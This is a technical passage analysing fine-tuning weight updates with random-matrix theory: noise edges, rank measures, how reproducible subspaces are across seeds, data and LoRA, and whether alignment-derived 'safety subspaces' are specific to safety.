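A direction above the Gaussian edge may not come from training. In OLMo 2's reinforcement-learning update, about 99 singular values per matrix exceed that edge, but only about 60 exceed the simulated rounding floor.

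Many papers summarise an update by a single rank instead of a count of singular values above the edge, and that rank depends heavily on how it is defined. Altaf compares five definitions. In the table, pᵢ is the share of the squared norm in direction i. The second column applies each definition to an artificial matrix with one singular value of 10 and 999 singular values of 1. The last two columns give Altaf's averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B, as a percentage of full rank.

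| Measure | Artificial matrix | SFT update | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count: values at least 1% of the largest | 1,000 | 97% | 99.6% |
| Effective rank: exponential of the entropy of σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 986 | 82% | 93% |
| Energy rank: directions needed for 90% of the squared norm | 891 | 54% | 72% |
| Participation ratio: 1/Σpᵢ² | 110 | 38% | 75% |
| Stable rank: 1/p₁ | 11 | 10% | 44% |

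All five measures correctly describe the same matrix. It has one strong direction and a long tail, and the measures weight these differently. The threshold count counts each direction in the tail as much as the top one, while stable rank depends only on the top direction's share of the squared norm. Real updates have the same kind of spectrum, so the SFT update looks almost random by the threshold count (2% below noise) but far from random by stable rank (78% below).

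These numbers are hard to interpret without their values for pure noise, which depend on the shape of the matrix. A p × q Gaussian matrix has a stable rank of about pq/(√p + √q)², which is 25% of full rank for a square matrix but 53% for the 128 × 896 key and value matrices. A stable rank of 25% would therefore be unremarkable in a square matrix but clear evidence of structure in the key and value matrices. For the energy rank, it takes 72% of the directions in pure noise to reach 90% of the squared norm, so a rule that keeps a fixed share of the squared norm will return a large subspace even when there is no signal.

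### Where training noise breaks the model

The formulas assume noise with equal variance in every entry. There is no reason to expect this from training, since some output units receive larger and more variable gradients than others. Unequal variance can make noise look like a signal. For example, if a 4,096 × 4,096 update contains no signal, but the noise in one output coordinate has twice the standard deviation of the rest, spiked-covariance theory gives a singular value of 2.31, well above the edge of 2. The corresponding left singular vector has a squared cosine of 2/3 with that coordinate.

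If the same coordinate is noisy in every rerun, the left singular vectors of two reruns will overlap by 0.44. An analyst who looks only at the output side would find a direction that stands out from the noise and recurs, although the updates average to zero. The analyst could detect this from the right singular vectors, which would not overlap, or from the cosine between the two flattened differences.

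Uneven noise also moves the detection threshold. *BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model* (2026) studies a symmetric noise matrix whose entries have random variances. Spreading out the variances usually raises the threshold, but can lower it if many of them are close to zero. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's general theorem covers a wide range of noise and requires only the singular value distribution of E. A user with one rerun can approximate this distribution from the difference between the runs and put it into φ and φ̃. The theorem also requires that the signal directions bear no special relation to those of the noise. In the noisy-coordinate example, a signal on that coordinate would violate this condition.

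A few very large entries can produce false signals too. A single entry of size a is a rank-one matrix of strength a/(τ√q), so in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix an entry exceeds the threshold once it is more than 64 times the typical entry. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) checks for this by shuffling all the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern across rows and columns but keeps the entries' sizes. Singular values that still stand out after shuffling come from individual large entries.

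The shape of the noise spectrum near its edge also affects how the cosine grows once θ passes the threshold. In the standard model, the density of singular values falls to zero like a square root, and the cosine grows smoothly from zero. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) shows that the cosine instead jumps straight to a positive value if the density vanishes faster than linearly. For a symmetric matrix, the squared cosine is −1/(θ²g′(λ)), where g(λ) is the average of 1/(λ − λₖ) over the noise eigenvalues λₖ and λ is the position of the signal's eigenvalue. The slope g′ is infinite at a square-root edge, which makes the cosine start at zero, but it is finite at the edge when the density vanishes faster than linearly.

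One example is a covariance matrix whose samples carry random weights, with few weights near the maximum. Training noise could plausibly behave similarly, because a few examples can produce much larger gradients than the rest. In finite matrices, Bocchi and colleagues find that informative directions can appear well below the theoretical threshold, but the result varies strongly from one sample to the next. For checkpoint differences, this would mean that one run could reveal a direction that an equally good rerun misses. *Eigenvalue Crossings and Discontinuous BBP Transitions in Spiked Euclidean Random Matrices* (2026) describes another way to get a jump, in which a direction unrelated to the signal has the largest eigenvalue until the signal's eigenvalue exceeds it.

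The number of signal directions is a further difficulty. The formulas assume that it stays fixed as the matrix grows, while Altaf's counts are 137 out of 2,048 for OLMo 2's SFT stage and tend to be higher in larger models. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, calculate what happens if a fixed fraction r of the directions carries signal of equal strength. For a small fraction in a square matrix, the signal values separate from the noise only if θ² exceeds about

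1 + 2.4r^{1/3}.

Because of the cube root, the threshold rises steeply while the share of directions carrying signal is still small. If 1% of the directions carry signal, the critical θ is about 1.23 instead of 1, so a signal of 1.2 would not separate from the noise, although it would be detectable under the simple formulas. *Singular vectors of sums of rectangular random matrices and optimal estimation* (Landau, Mel and Ganguli, 2023) extends the theory of singular vectors to such high-rank signals.

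Even a division into signal values and a noise bulk may be too simple for language models. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, find that a fixed bulk with a few outliers describes image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. In language-model pretraining, which has far more possible outputs, they find that training reshapes the whole bulk. They also point out that learned directions depend on the network's initial random weights, whereas standard spiked models assume that signal and noise are independent. Their theory starts from random weights, so it doesn't transfer directly to fine-tuning, but signal and noise may well be related there too.

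The theory can still be a useful guide to real transformers. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (Subedi, Shen and Zhao, 2026) estimated subspaces from the internal activations of BERT, a small language model, and compared them with subspaces from the full training set. The error followed the same qualitative pattern as in a synthetic spiked model, rising quickly once there were about ten times as many dimensions as examples. This supports using the spiked model for activations, where the noise comes from having too few examples. The model still needs to be tested on weight differences, because their noise has a different source.

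### Structure is not repeatability

Even if a direction exceeds a noise edge that accounts for all of this, it may not recur in another run. The brain-encoding adapters would pass any such test, but their updates had little in common across seeds.

The spiked model does, however, predict how much the top directions of two reruns should overlap, which can be tested by rerunning the training. If the norm of the whole update sets the noise level, the top singular value in units of τ√q is 1/√s, where s is the stable rank as a fraction of full rank. In Altaf's SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B, s averages 0.032 over the query matrices, which gives a top singular value of about 5.6 and a signal strength of 5.4. The predicted overlap is then about 0.93. This estimate is somewhat low because it counts the signal's own norm as noise. A measured overlap far below it would mean that the top direction contains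 structure specific to one run, which no Gaussian edge can detect.

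## How much the subspace changes with seed and data

Under the spiked model, the top directions of two training runs should overlap by about 0.93. Repeating the training can test this prediction, but the test measures different things depending on what changes between the runs.

### Designing the reruns

The seed and the data sample should vary separately, while the starting checkpoint, loss, optimizer, learning rate, number of steps and numerical format stay fixed. The smallest such design has four runs, which combine each of two seeds with each of two data samples that share no examples. Of the six pairs of runs, two differ only in the seed, two only in the data, and two in both. Repeating one run exactly also measures numerical error.

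Suppose the run with seed s and sample d gives

ΔW_sd = S + F_s + G_d + H_sd,

where S recurs in every run, F depends only on the seed, G only on the data, and H on the combination. If F, G and H are independent and average to zero, the expected inner product of two updates is

- ‖S‖²_F for runs that share neither seed nor data
- ‖S‖²_F plus the average ‖F‖²_F for runs that share only the seed
- ‖S‖²_F plus the average ‖G‖²_F for runs that share only the data.

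Subtracting the first from each of the others gives the size of each effect. In full fine-tuning, F should be small because the order of one set of examples has little meaning for another set. In LoRA, the initial A matrix is worth seeding separately.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) separates these factors by comparing pairs of runs that differ in seed, data or algorithm. It measures overlap in which weights changed, not in singular directions, and gives the overlap expected by chance for each pair. The two sets of changed weights often overlapped about twice as much as random sets would. Some of this overlap could come from rounding if training kept the weights only in bf16.

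A rerun study should report the chance level of overlap, k/m, for each matrix and each side. The rescaled overlap (overlap − k/m)/(1 − k/m) is 0 at chance and 1 for identical subspaces, so it can be compared across matrices of different shapes.

The comparison should also use ΔW rather than the full weights. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared the top 256 left singular directions of W before and after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the Alpaca instruction data. Their score, the average cosine of the worst-aligned directions, was 0.976 after fine-tuning on a tenth of the data and still 0.889 after fine-tuning on all of it. Two reruns both keep most of the base model's directions, so their full weights would look alike even if their updates had nothing in common.

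Altaf reports an overlap of 0.32 between two SFT runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with an interval of 0.30 to 0.33 from a bootstrap over layers, which repeatedly resamples the layers with replacement and averages their overlaps. Altaf warns that this interval does not describe variation between training runs. All the layers come from the same two runs, so anything that shifted a whole run, such as an unusual order of examples early in training, would affect every resample. A third run could overlap with the first by 0.2 without contradicting the interval. Estimating variation between runs takes several runs, and the bootstrap should then resample whole runs. Resampling pairs would overstate the evidence, because pairs that share a run are not independent.

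With several reruns, a user can also measure how often each direction recurs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* does this for 96 autoencoders trained with different seeds, counting a feature as present in another run if that run has a feature whose cosine with it is at least 0.7. Many features recur in nearly every run, a smaller group recurs in almost none, and few fall in between. For weight updates, the equivalent of the cosine is ‖U₂ᵀuᵢ‖², the share of direction uᵢ's squared length that lies in the other run's subspace.

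### Full fine-tuning

Altaf fully fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on three kinds of data: 10,000 instruction examples (SFT), Wikipedia text and Python code. Altaf repeated every run with a new seed and a new data sample. Two more runs applied DPO to the SFT version of Qwen. The overlaps below are for the top-16 left subspaces, averaged over all attention and feed-forward matrices, and the cosines are between the flattened updates.

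| Pair of runs | Overlap, Qwen | Overlap, SmolLM2 | Cosine, Qwen | Cosine, SmolLM2 | Shared training rows, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, rerun | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Wikipedia, rerun | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 1% |
| Code, rerun | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 6% |
| DPO, rerun | 0.28 | – | 0.08 | – | 16% |
| SFT and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.004 | – |
| SFT and code | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.004 | – |
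| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.003 | – |
| SFT and random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 | – | – | – |

The rerun overlaps are many times the chance level, but most are far from 1. An overlap of 0.32 means that the 16 squared cosines add up to about 5. This could happen if five directions recur exactly and the other eleven don't recur at all, or if all sixteen recur in part.

The table doesn't separate the effect of the seed from that of the data, but shared examples are not the main reason for the agreement. The two Wikipedia runs on Qwen have only 1% of their rows in common and still overlap by 0.30, almost as much as the SFT runs. The full four-run design would take about 11 hours on a single GPU with 6 GB of memory, based on the 2.8 hours that one SFT run on Qwen took.

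Judging by the cosines, 8% of the squared norm recurs on Qwen for Wikipedia, code and DPO, and 19% for SFT, though the SFT figure may be too high because of the shared rows. Most of the change a single run makes to Qwen's weights would therefore be different in another run. On SmolLM2, between a third and two fifths of the squared norm recurs.

The singular values, by contrast, are almost the same across runs, as expected from perturbation theory. The two SFT runs on Qwen have stable ranks of 0.097 and 0.096 of full rank, and their updates have norms of 10.4 and 10.5. Two runs with matching spectra may therefore still have quite different subspaces.

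Runs on different kinds of data overlap by 0.20 to 0.22 on Qwen, although their cosines are close to zero. Altaf attributes this to directions that fine-tuning uses whatever the data. In ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, the runs share some output directions uᵢ but pair them with different input directions vᵢ or opposite signs. Such general directions could account for about two thirds of the overlap between SFT reruns on Qwen, but only about a quarter on SmolLM2. The right subspaces give the same ordering but overlap less between runs on different data, so in full fine-tuning the input directions depend more on the training data than the output directions do.

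SmolLM2's updates are also more concentrated than Qwen's, with a stable rank for SFT that is 2.5% of full rank. Stronger directions should be easier to recover, which could explain the better agreement, but two models are too few to establish this.

### From overlap to accuracy

The DPO reruns on Qwen overlap by 0.28. If the noise is independent between runs, the square root of that overlap, 0.53, estimates the squared cosine of the angle between an estimated direction and the true one. A typical estimated direction would then be about 43° from the true one, or further if the directions differ in strength.

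In a square matrix, a squared cosine of 0.53 corresponds to a signal of strength θ = 1.46 and an observed singular value of 2.14, only 7% above the noise edge of 2. The top DPO direction holds 5.8% of the update's squared norm on average, compared with 0.6% for the top direction of a random matrix, so its singular value is about three times the noise edge. For a signal that strong, the spiked model predicts an overlap of 0.94.

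The measured overlap covers 16 directions, most of them weaker than the first. If the singular values fall as a power of their rank and reach the noise edge at the 22nd direction, the average count for the released Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct model, then the second singular value is 78% of the first. This is close to the 75% or so implied by the DPO update's stable ranks with and without the top direction. Under these assumptions, the predicted overlap for the top 16 is roughly 0.67, more than twice the measured 0.28. For the prediction to match the measurement, the singular values of directions 3 to 16 would have to be within about 5% of the edge on average.

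The calculation treats every matrix as square and uses a count from another update, so the 0.67 could be well off. But if the gap is real, training noise is not spread evenly over all directions like Gaussian noise. Some of it must be in strong directions that change from run to run. Low-rank gradients could cause this, because a few unusual batches could then each add a strong direction to the update. Altaf cites earlier work showing that gradients are approximately low-rank, but does not test whether this explains the concentrated updates. Changing the data sample could also produce such directions, if training on each sample changes the model in its own way.

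Noise can also inflate the overlap between runs if the same output coordinates are noisy in each. Such noise would produce overlaps like those between the SFT, Wikipedia and code runs. Part of the 0.28 may therefore be unrelated to what DPO taught the model, which would make the shortfall larger.

A direction's singular value in one checkpoint difference is therefore a poor guide to whether the direction will recur. Anyone who predicts overlap from singular values will probably keep too many directions. If even one rerun is available, a safer method is to compute ‖U₂ᵀuᵢ‖² for each direction and drop those with low values.

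### LoRA keeps its outputs and loses its inputs

When Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA in 2021, they compared rank-64 adapters trained from two random seeds. More recent work explains why the two sides of a LoRA update behave so differently in such comparisons.

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a fixed set of maths solutions, using rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices. They ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with two seeds at three learning rates. The top output directions of the two runs had a cosine of 0.99, averaged over 144 matrices, while the top input directions had a cosine of 0.07 at the lowest learning rate. For comparison, two random directions in 2,560 dimensions, the model's width, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.016.

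The asymmetry comes from how LoRA starts. B is zero at first, so the first step changes only B. If G is the gradient for the full weight matrix, A₀ the random initial A, and η the learning rate, one step of plain gradient descent gives B = −ηGA₀ᵀ, and therefore

ΔW = −ηGA₀ᵀA₀,

up to LoRA's scaling constant. The output directions come from G, which depends on the model and the data. The input directions have to lie in the span of the r random rows of A₀, so a new seed moves them even if G is exactly the same. Later steps do train A, but Ban and Ji found that its directions barely change between the start and the end of fine-tuning.

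In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) point out that the updates of two LoRA adapters with identical gradients but independent A matrices would have a cosine of only about r/d, where r is the rank and d is the number of inputs. They trained a rank-8 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 150 Wikipedia articles. The average cosine between these adapters' updates was 0.0066, against a baseline of 0.0018. Despite the low cosines, each update clearly reflected the subject of its training article, as 71% of an adapter's six nearest neighbours came from the same subject area, compared with 16% by chance.

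A tiny cosine between two LoRA runs is therefore weak evidence that they learned different things. For example, the brain-encoding adapters' cosine of 0.026 between seeds may largely reflect their initial A matrices, and their output directions could still agree well.

For Nikolich and colleagues' adapters, r/d is about 0.013. The cosine between the two seeds' full updates was 0.07 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.36 at 5 × 10⁻⁵. A higher learning rate moves A further from its random start, and A appears to move towards some of the same inputs in both runs.

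Nikolich and colleagues also tested whether the two runs had found different solutions by measuring the loss along a straight line from one update to the other. If the runs had settled in separate regions, the loss would normally rise in between (a loss barrier). At the midpoint it was only 0.004 higher. The midpoint averages the two updates, which keeps what they share and halves what belongs to only one of them. The model evidently works about equally well with either set of input directions, or with a blend of both.

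It therefore matters which side a safety projector acts on. A left projector onto one run's top output direction would keep 98% of the squared length of the other run's top output direction, while a right projector onto the top input direction would keep about 0.5% of the squared length of the other run's top input direction. Methods that use only the left side, such as LoX and Safe LoRA, would have an advantage if they took their weight difference from a LoRA run.

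The output agreement is far higher than in Altaf's experiments, and it doesn't fade quickly beyond the first direction. The top-8 subspaces of the two seeds were a median of 26° apart, compared with 76° for unrelated runs. But Nikolich and colleagues kept the data fixed, trained adapters instead of all the weights, and used a larger model and more examples, any of which could account for the difference. If the fixed data explains it, a developer who repeats the training with only a new seed will greatly overestimate how stable the subspace is.

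### Changing the training method

The same experiments show how much the training method matters. Nikolich and colleagues used several methods to train models from one seed on the same pool of solutions, and compared each with SFT. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) uses only the correct solutions. DFT multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token. Offline GRPO weights each solution by how its reward compares with the average reward for that problem.

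| Change from the SFT run | Cosine of top output directions | Cosine of top input directions | Cosine of full updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed | 0.99 | 0.07 at the lowest learning rate | 0.07–0.36 |
| RFT, same seed | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98 |
| Offline GRPO, same seed | 0.78–0.80 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.74 |
| DFT, same seed | 0.64–0.67 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| DPO, same seed | 0.11 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.06 |

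Runs with the same seed also share A₀, so their high agreement on the input side is partly built in. The output side is more informative, and there changing the method can matter much more than changing the seed. The top output directions of SFT and DPO are almost unrelated, and the least aligned directions in their top-10 subspaces are about 90° apart. DPO also used a tenth of the learning rate and about a fortieth of the training rows, so the loss function may not be the only cause. But these settings normally differ in practice too, so someone who runs SFT on publicly available safety data to stand in for a developer's DPO stage could get a subspace largely unrelated to the one from that stage.

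### Rotation during training

The subspace also depends on when training stops. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked rank-16 adapters as eight Llama and Qwen models were trained on maths problems. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared the singular subspaces at step 5 with those at later steps, using the same overlap measure as Altaf but with all 16 directions of the adapter.

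At small learning rates, reinforcement learning rotated the subspace much faster than SFT did. The gap narrowed as the learning rate increased. To find the cause, Liu and colleagues changed SFT into reinforcement learning one component at a time. Training on the model's own correct answers still behaved like SFT. The faster rotation appeared when they subtracted the average reward for each prompt from the reward of each answer to it. According to their theoretical analysis, this subtraction cancels much of the gradient that the answers share. The shared gradient keeps successive updates pointing in similar directions, so reducing it gives gradient noise more influence.

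This might make subspaces from reinforcement learning less repeatable across seeds, but rotation within a single run doesn't establish that, because the subspaces from two runs could each rotate far and still end up the same.

Liu and colleagues also reversed the initialisation, starting A at zero and B at random. The input side then rotated more than the output side. By the same reasoning, the output directions of such an adapter should depend on the seed, and a left projector would lose its advantage. Anyone who builds a subspace from a LoRA run therefore needs to know which factor started at zero.

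The subspace also depends on training length in full fine-tuning. Altaf trained another code model on 2.5 to 2.7 times as many tokens, including 97% of the rows from the original code run. Its subspace overlapped with the original one by 0.37 on Qwen and 0.54 on SmolLM2. These overlaps are higher than those for the ordinary code reruns but still far below 1. Stopping a rerun at a different step or releasing a later checkpoint may therefore change the subspace considerably, even if the data hardly changes.

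### What more runs buy

In the spiked model, averaging the updates of T reruns raises θ² by a factor of T. If one run gives a squared cosine of 0.53 in a square matrix, averaging two would give 0.76, four 0.88 and eight 0.94. Five runs are enough to pass 0.9. These figures are for Gaussian noise, but averaging also suppresses strong run-specific directions if they are independent across runs.

Estimating the input side of a LoRA update would take more runs. The top input directions from two seeds have a cosine of 0.07, which suggests that each has a squared cosine of about 0.07 with the direction they share. Averaging about 13 runs would raise this squared cosine to one half.

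In the largest attempt to pool models, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, 2025) combined 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task. They found that 16 or fewer directions held most of the information in every layer. Adapters for tasks outside the collection still worked well when projected onto this shared subspace, but performed much worse when projected onto the remaining directions.

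They also prove a bound on the error of such a pooled subspace. Let P be the true shared projector and P̃ the estimate from T tasks. With high probability,

‖P̃ − P‖ ≤ (2/γ)(cB²/√T + 2Bη̄ + q).

Here γ is the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the next one, B is an upper bound on the size of each task's true solution, η̄ is the average error in learning a single task, q is the average squared error, and c depends on the required confidence. Quadrupling the number of models halves the first term, but adding models does not shrink the terms with η̄ and q.

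If each rerun's update ΔW is a shared part S plus independent noise E, pooling subspaces averages ΔWΔWᵀ, which tends to SSᵀ plus the average of EEᵀ. The noise term never cancels, because EEᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. If the noise is equally strong in every output direction, it adds equally to every eigenvalue and doesn't change the eigenvectors. If some outputs are always noisier, they will stay in the pooled subspace however many runs are pooled. Averaging the updates before taking singular vectors avoids this, because the errors can then cancel. Pooling ΔWΔWᵀ makes sense only if the user wants output directions that recur even when their inputs or signs do not.

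The theorem is about the functions that models learn, and it applies to weights only under an idealised linear approximation. Kaushik and colleagues present it as motivation, not proof. Their experiments suggest that the quality of the subspace estimate depends on the number of models. Projecting nine ResNet-50 image classifiers trained from scratch onto the shared subspace reduced their average accuracy from 81.0% to 77.9%, and Kaushik and colleagues describe the estimate from so few models as relatively poor.

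A universal subspace contains what fine-tuning on many unrelated tasks has in common, much like the directions that Altaf's SFT, Wikipedia and code runs share. A safety user wants to know what one alignment recipe reliably changes, and estimating that requires a pool of reruns of that recipe.

### Stability along one model's path

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports the highest published stability figures for a safety subspace. Its method protects safety while a model goes through several rounds of LoRA fine-tuning. It estimates the subspace from 500 prompts with safe responses rather than from a checkpoint difference. For each example, it computes the gradient g of the response's log-probability with respect to the LoRA parameters. The average of ggᵀ is the empirical Fisher information matrix, and its top eigenvectors are the parameter directions that affect the safe responses most.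 About eight of them account for 90% of the total in each layer.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, then legal, then coding data, and compared the safety subspace before and after each stage. The average cosines were 0.91, 0.89 and 0.87, respectively. Between the original and final models, the average cosine was 0.82, compared with 0.006 for random subspaces.

These figures describe one model as it changes, so they cannot show whether a second training run would produce the same subspace. All four estimates start from the same aligned checkpoint and contain the noise specific to it. A direction that happened to matter only in this model could persist through all three stages.

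The method itself also produces some of the agreement. After each stage, it computes new safety directions, combines them with the old ones, and takes the leading singular vectors of the combined set. If it keeps as many directions as before, each merged direction lies halfway between an old direction and the matching new one. New directions 60° from the old ones would therefore give merged directions only 30° from the old ones, with a cosine of 0.87. Keeping extra directions would preserve even more of the old subspace. Measuring how far the safety directions moved would require comparing the new estimate with the old one before merging.

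Guo and colleagues ran their pipeline with five seeds, but comparing the subspaces across seeds would require first converting directions in the LoRA parameters into directions of ΔW. Two runs could make the same change to the model with different LoRA parameters, because BR and R⁻¹A have the same product as B and A for any invertible R.

For a user who wants to protect a single model through successive rounds of fine-tuning, stability along that model's path still matters most. The subspace moves enough along that path to affect safety. Guo and colleagues got a final safety score of 80.1 out of 100 when they kept the original safety directions throughout, and 85.2 when they updated the directions after each stage.

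## Whether a reproducible subspace is specific to safety

A direction can recur in every rerun of safety training because all fine-tuning uses it. Altaf's runs on instructions, Wikipedia text and code share more output directions than expected by chance. So does a run on Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled, which leaves little to learn beyond word frequencies. The update from that run overlaps with the SFT update by 0.17 on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.10 on SmolLM2-360M, four to five times the chance level. Such directions would be stable across reruns, but protecting them would restrict ordinary learning as well as harmful changes.

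If a subspace is specific to safety, updates that change a model's safety should lie in it more than other updates do, and edits within it should affect safety more than they affect other abilities.

### Projecting useful and harmful updates

Ponkshe and colleagues tested both conditions on two Llama and three Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each official aligned model on 20,000 maths problems to get a useful update, and separately on 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, to get a harmful one. They then projected each update onto the top-k left subspace of the alignment update, which is the aligned model's weights minus the base model's, and added the projected part back to the aligned model. They measured usefulness on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and harmfulness by having another language model score answers to AdvBench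 prompts from 1 to 5.

Two controls keep the same number of directions, k. The random-k control picks k of the alignment update's singular vectors without regard to their strength. The random control takes the top k singular vectors of a random matrix.

The share of an update's squared norm inside the subspace rose in proportion to k. This share was about the same for useful and harmful updates, and for the alignment subspace and both controls. This is a weak test because most of an update's squared norm is in its many weak directions, which can hide a difference among the few strong ones.

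The test scores are more informative. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of the full fine-tuning effect remained when the projection kept a quarter of the directions.

| Model | Maths gain kept: top-k | Maths gain kept: random-k | Harm kept: top-k | Harm kept: random-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
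| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

In all five models, the alignment subspace preserved more of the harm from fine-tuning than a random subspace of the same size. In Llama-2-7B, for example, harmful fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping only the part of the update in the top quarter of alignment directions gave a score of 2.34, and keeping only the part in a random subspace of the same size gave 1.91. This contradicts the usual rationale for Safe LoRA and CSULoRA, which preserve the part of an adapter inside the alignment subspace on the assumption that the harm is outside it.

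Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful updates alike, and so reflect the model's general sensitivity to change. In their table, though, top-k kept on average 21 percentage points more of the harm than random-k did, and only 10 points more of the maths gain. This difference could reflect slight specificity to safety, but the maths figures are very imprecise. The paper reports accuracy to two decimal places, and for Qwen2.5-7B a change of 0.01 is 14% of the gain. Each update also comes from only one training run.

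The imbalance nearly disappeared when Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on maths data in which one-fifth of the examples were harmful. With a quarter of the directions, top-k kept only 6 points more of the harm than random-k and 3 points more of the maths gain. In Llama-2-7B, top-k had no advantage on either measure.

They also tried removing the top alignment directions from the mixed update, which lowered harmfulness and maths accuracy together. Compared with removing random directions, this lowered accuracy faster and did not reduce harmfulness more, so the alignment subspace was a worse filter than a random one.

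Damage to the models doesn't seem to explain these results. On Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3B, scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, varied by only about one point across the projections, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts. Projecting one layer at a time, in ten layers of the 1.5B model, didn't separate safety from learning either. A Llama-3.2-1B model that the researchers aligned with DPO showed the same pattern.

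The evidence about narrower safety training is weaker. Ponkshe and colleagues also built subspaces from base models fine-tuned only on answers labelled safe, but this training didn't make the models very safe. Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat model scores 1.74. Because the drop was less than a third of the chat model's, the update may not contain much of whatever makes the chat model refuse.

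### Which updates share directions

Safety might still occupy directions outside the top alignment subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such directions by measuring the overlap between the dominant subspaces of the alignment, useful and harmful updates. For each update, they kept enough directions to account for a chosen share of its squared norm. Alignment makes a model safer and harmful fine-tuning makes it less safe, so a common safety subspace should make these two updates overlap unusually strongly.

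The alignment, useful and harmful updates all overlapped with one another more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. For the official models, the useful and harmful updates were the closest pair. When the researchers replaced the alignment update with their own safety-tuning update, the new update was much closer to the useful update than to the harmful one.

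The training set-up could explain part of this, because two updates made with the same recipe may be similar whatever data they were trained on. For the official models, the useful and harmful updates share a starting checkpoint, an optimizer and a learning rate, while the developer produced the alignment update with its own recipe, starting from the base model.

Rounding could also make the two updates more similar. Ponkshe and colleagues loaded the base models in bf16 and don't mention an fp32 master copy. If they trained without one, a typical step at their learning rate of 10⁻⁵ could not change any weight larger than about 0.005. Both updates would then be limited to the same small weights.

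Both explanations are weaker for the safety-tuning comparison, because the researchers trained all three updates themselves. But with 32 examples per step and one pass through the data, the useful run took 625 steps and the harmful run only 125. The shorter run probably gives a noisier subspace, and noise alone would lower its overlap with the safety update.

### Correcting an overlap for noise

Noise lowers the measured overlap between the subspaces estimated from two kinds of training, even if the true subspaces are identical. Repeating the training runs makes it possible to correct for this.

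Let u_A and u_B be the true top directions for tasks A and B, and let a_A² and a_B² be the squared cosines between each direction and its estimate from one run. In the spiked model, independent noise multiplies the true overlap by both squared cosines, so the measured overlap is about

o_AB = a_A² a_B² (u_Aᵀu_B)².

The rerun overlaps are r_A = a_A⁴ and r_B = a_B⁴, so their geometric mean, √(r_A r_B), is exactly the factor by which noise has reduced o_AB. Dividing by it gives the true overlap:

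(u_Aᵀu_B)² ≈ o_AB / √(r_A r_B).

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the same kind of correction in 1904 for correlations between imperfect test scores.

On Qwen, the subspaces from Altaf's SFT and Wikipedia runs overlap by 0.22. Reruns of the SFT training overlap with each other by 0.32, and reruns of the Wikipedia training by 0.30. Correcting for this variation between reruns gives an overlap of 0.22/√(0.32 × 0.30) = 0.71. The same correction on SmolLM2 gives 0.13/√(0.51 × 0.49) = 0.26.

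| Pair of tasks | Qwen, measured | Qwen, corrected | SmolLM2, measured | SmolLM2, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| SFT and code | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

Subtracting the chance level (0.04 for Qwen and 0.02 for SmolLM2) from every overlap before correcting lowers the corrected values slightly, to 0.67 and 0.23 for SFT and Wikipedia.

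The corrected overlap on Qwen suggests that most of the output directions that recur are common to instructions and Wikipedia text, whereas the uncorrected value of 0.22 suggests that the two use mostly different directions. On SmolLM2, the tasks differ far more, even after the correction. A study of safety subspaces on one of these models could easily reach the opposite conclusion from a study on the other.

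The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The noise must be independent between runs. Altaf's two SFT runs on Qwen share 19% of their training rows, which could inflate their rerun overlap and make the correction too small. If the same output coordinates are noisy in every task, the overlap between tasks is inflated too, and the corrected value may be too high.
- All the kept directions should be about equally accurate. If a few recur almost perfectly and the rest hardly at all, the correction is only approximate.
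- The rerun overlaps must be well above chance. Otherwise the formula divides by a small and uncertain number and can give values above 1.
- The average over matrices should behave like a typical matrix. It would be better to correct each matrix separately, but the published figures are averages.

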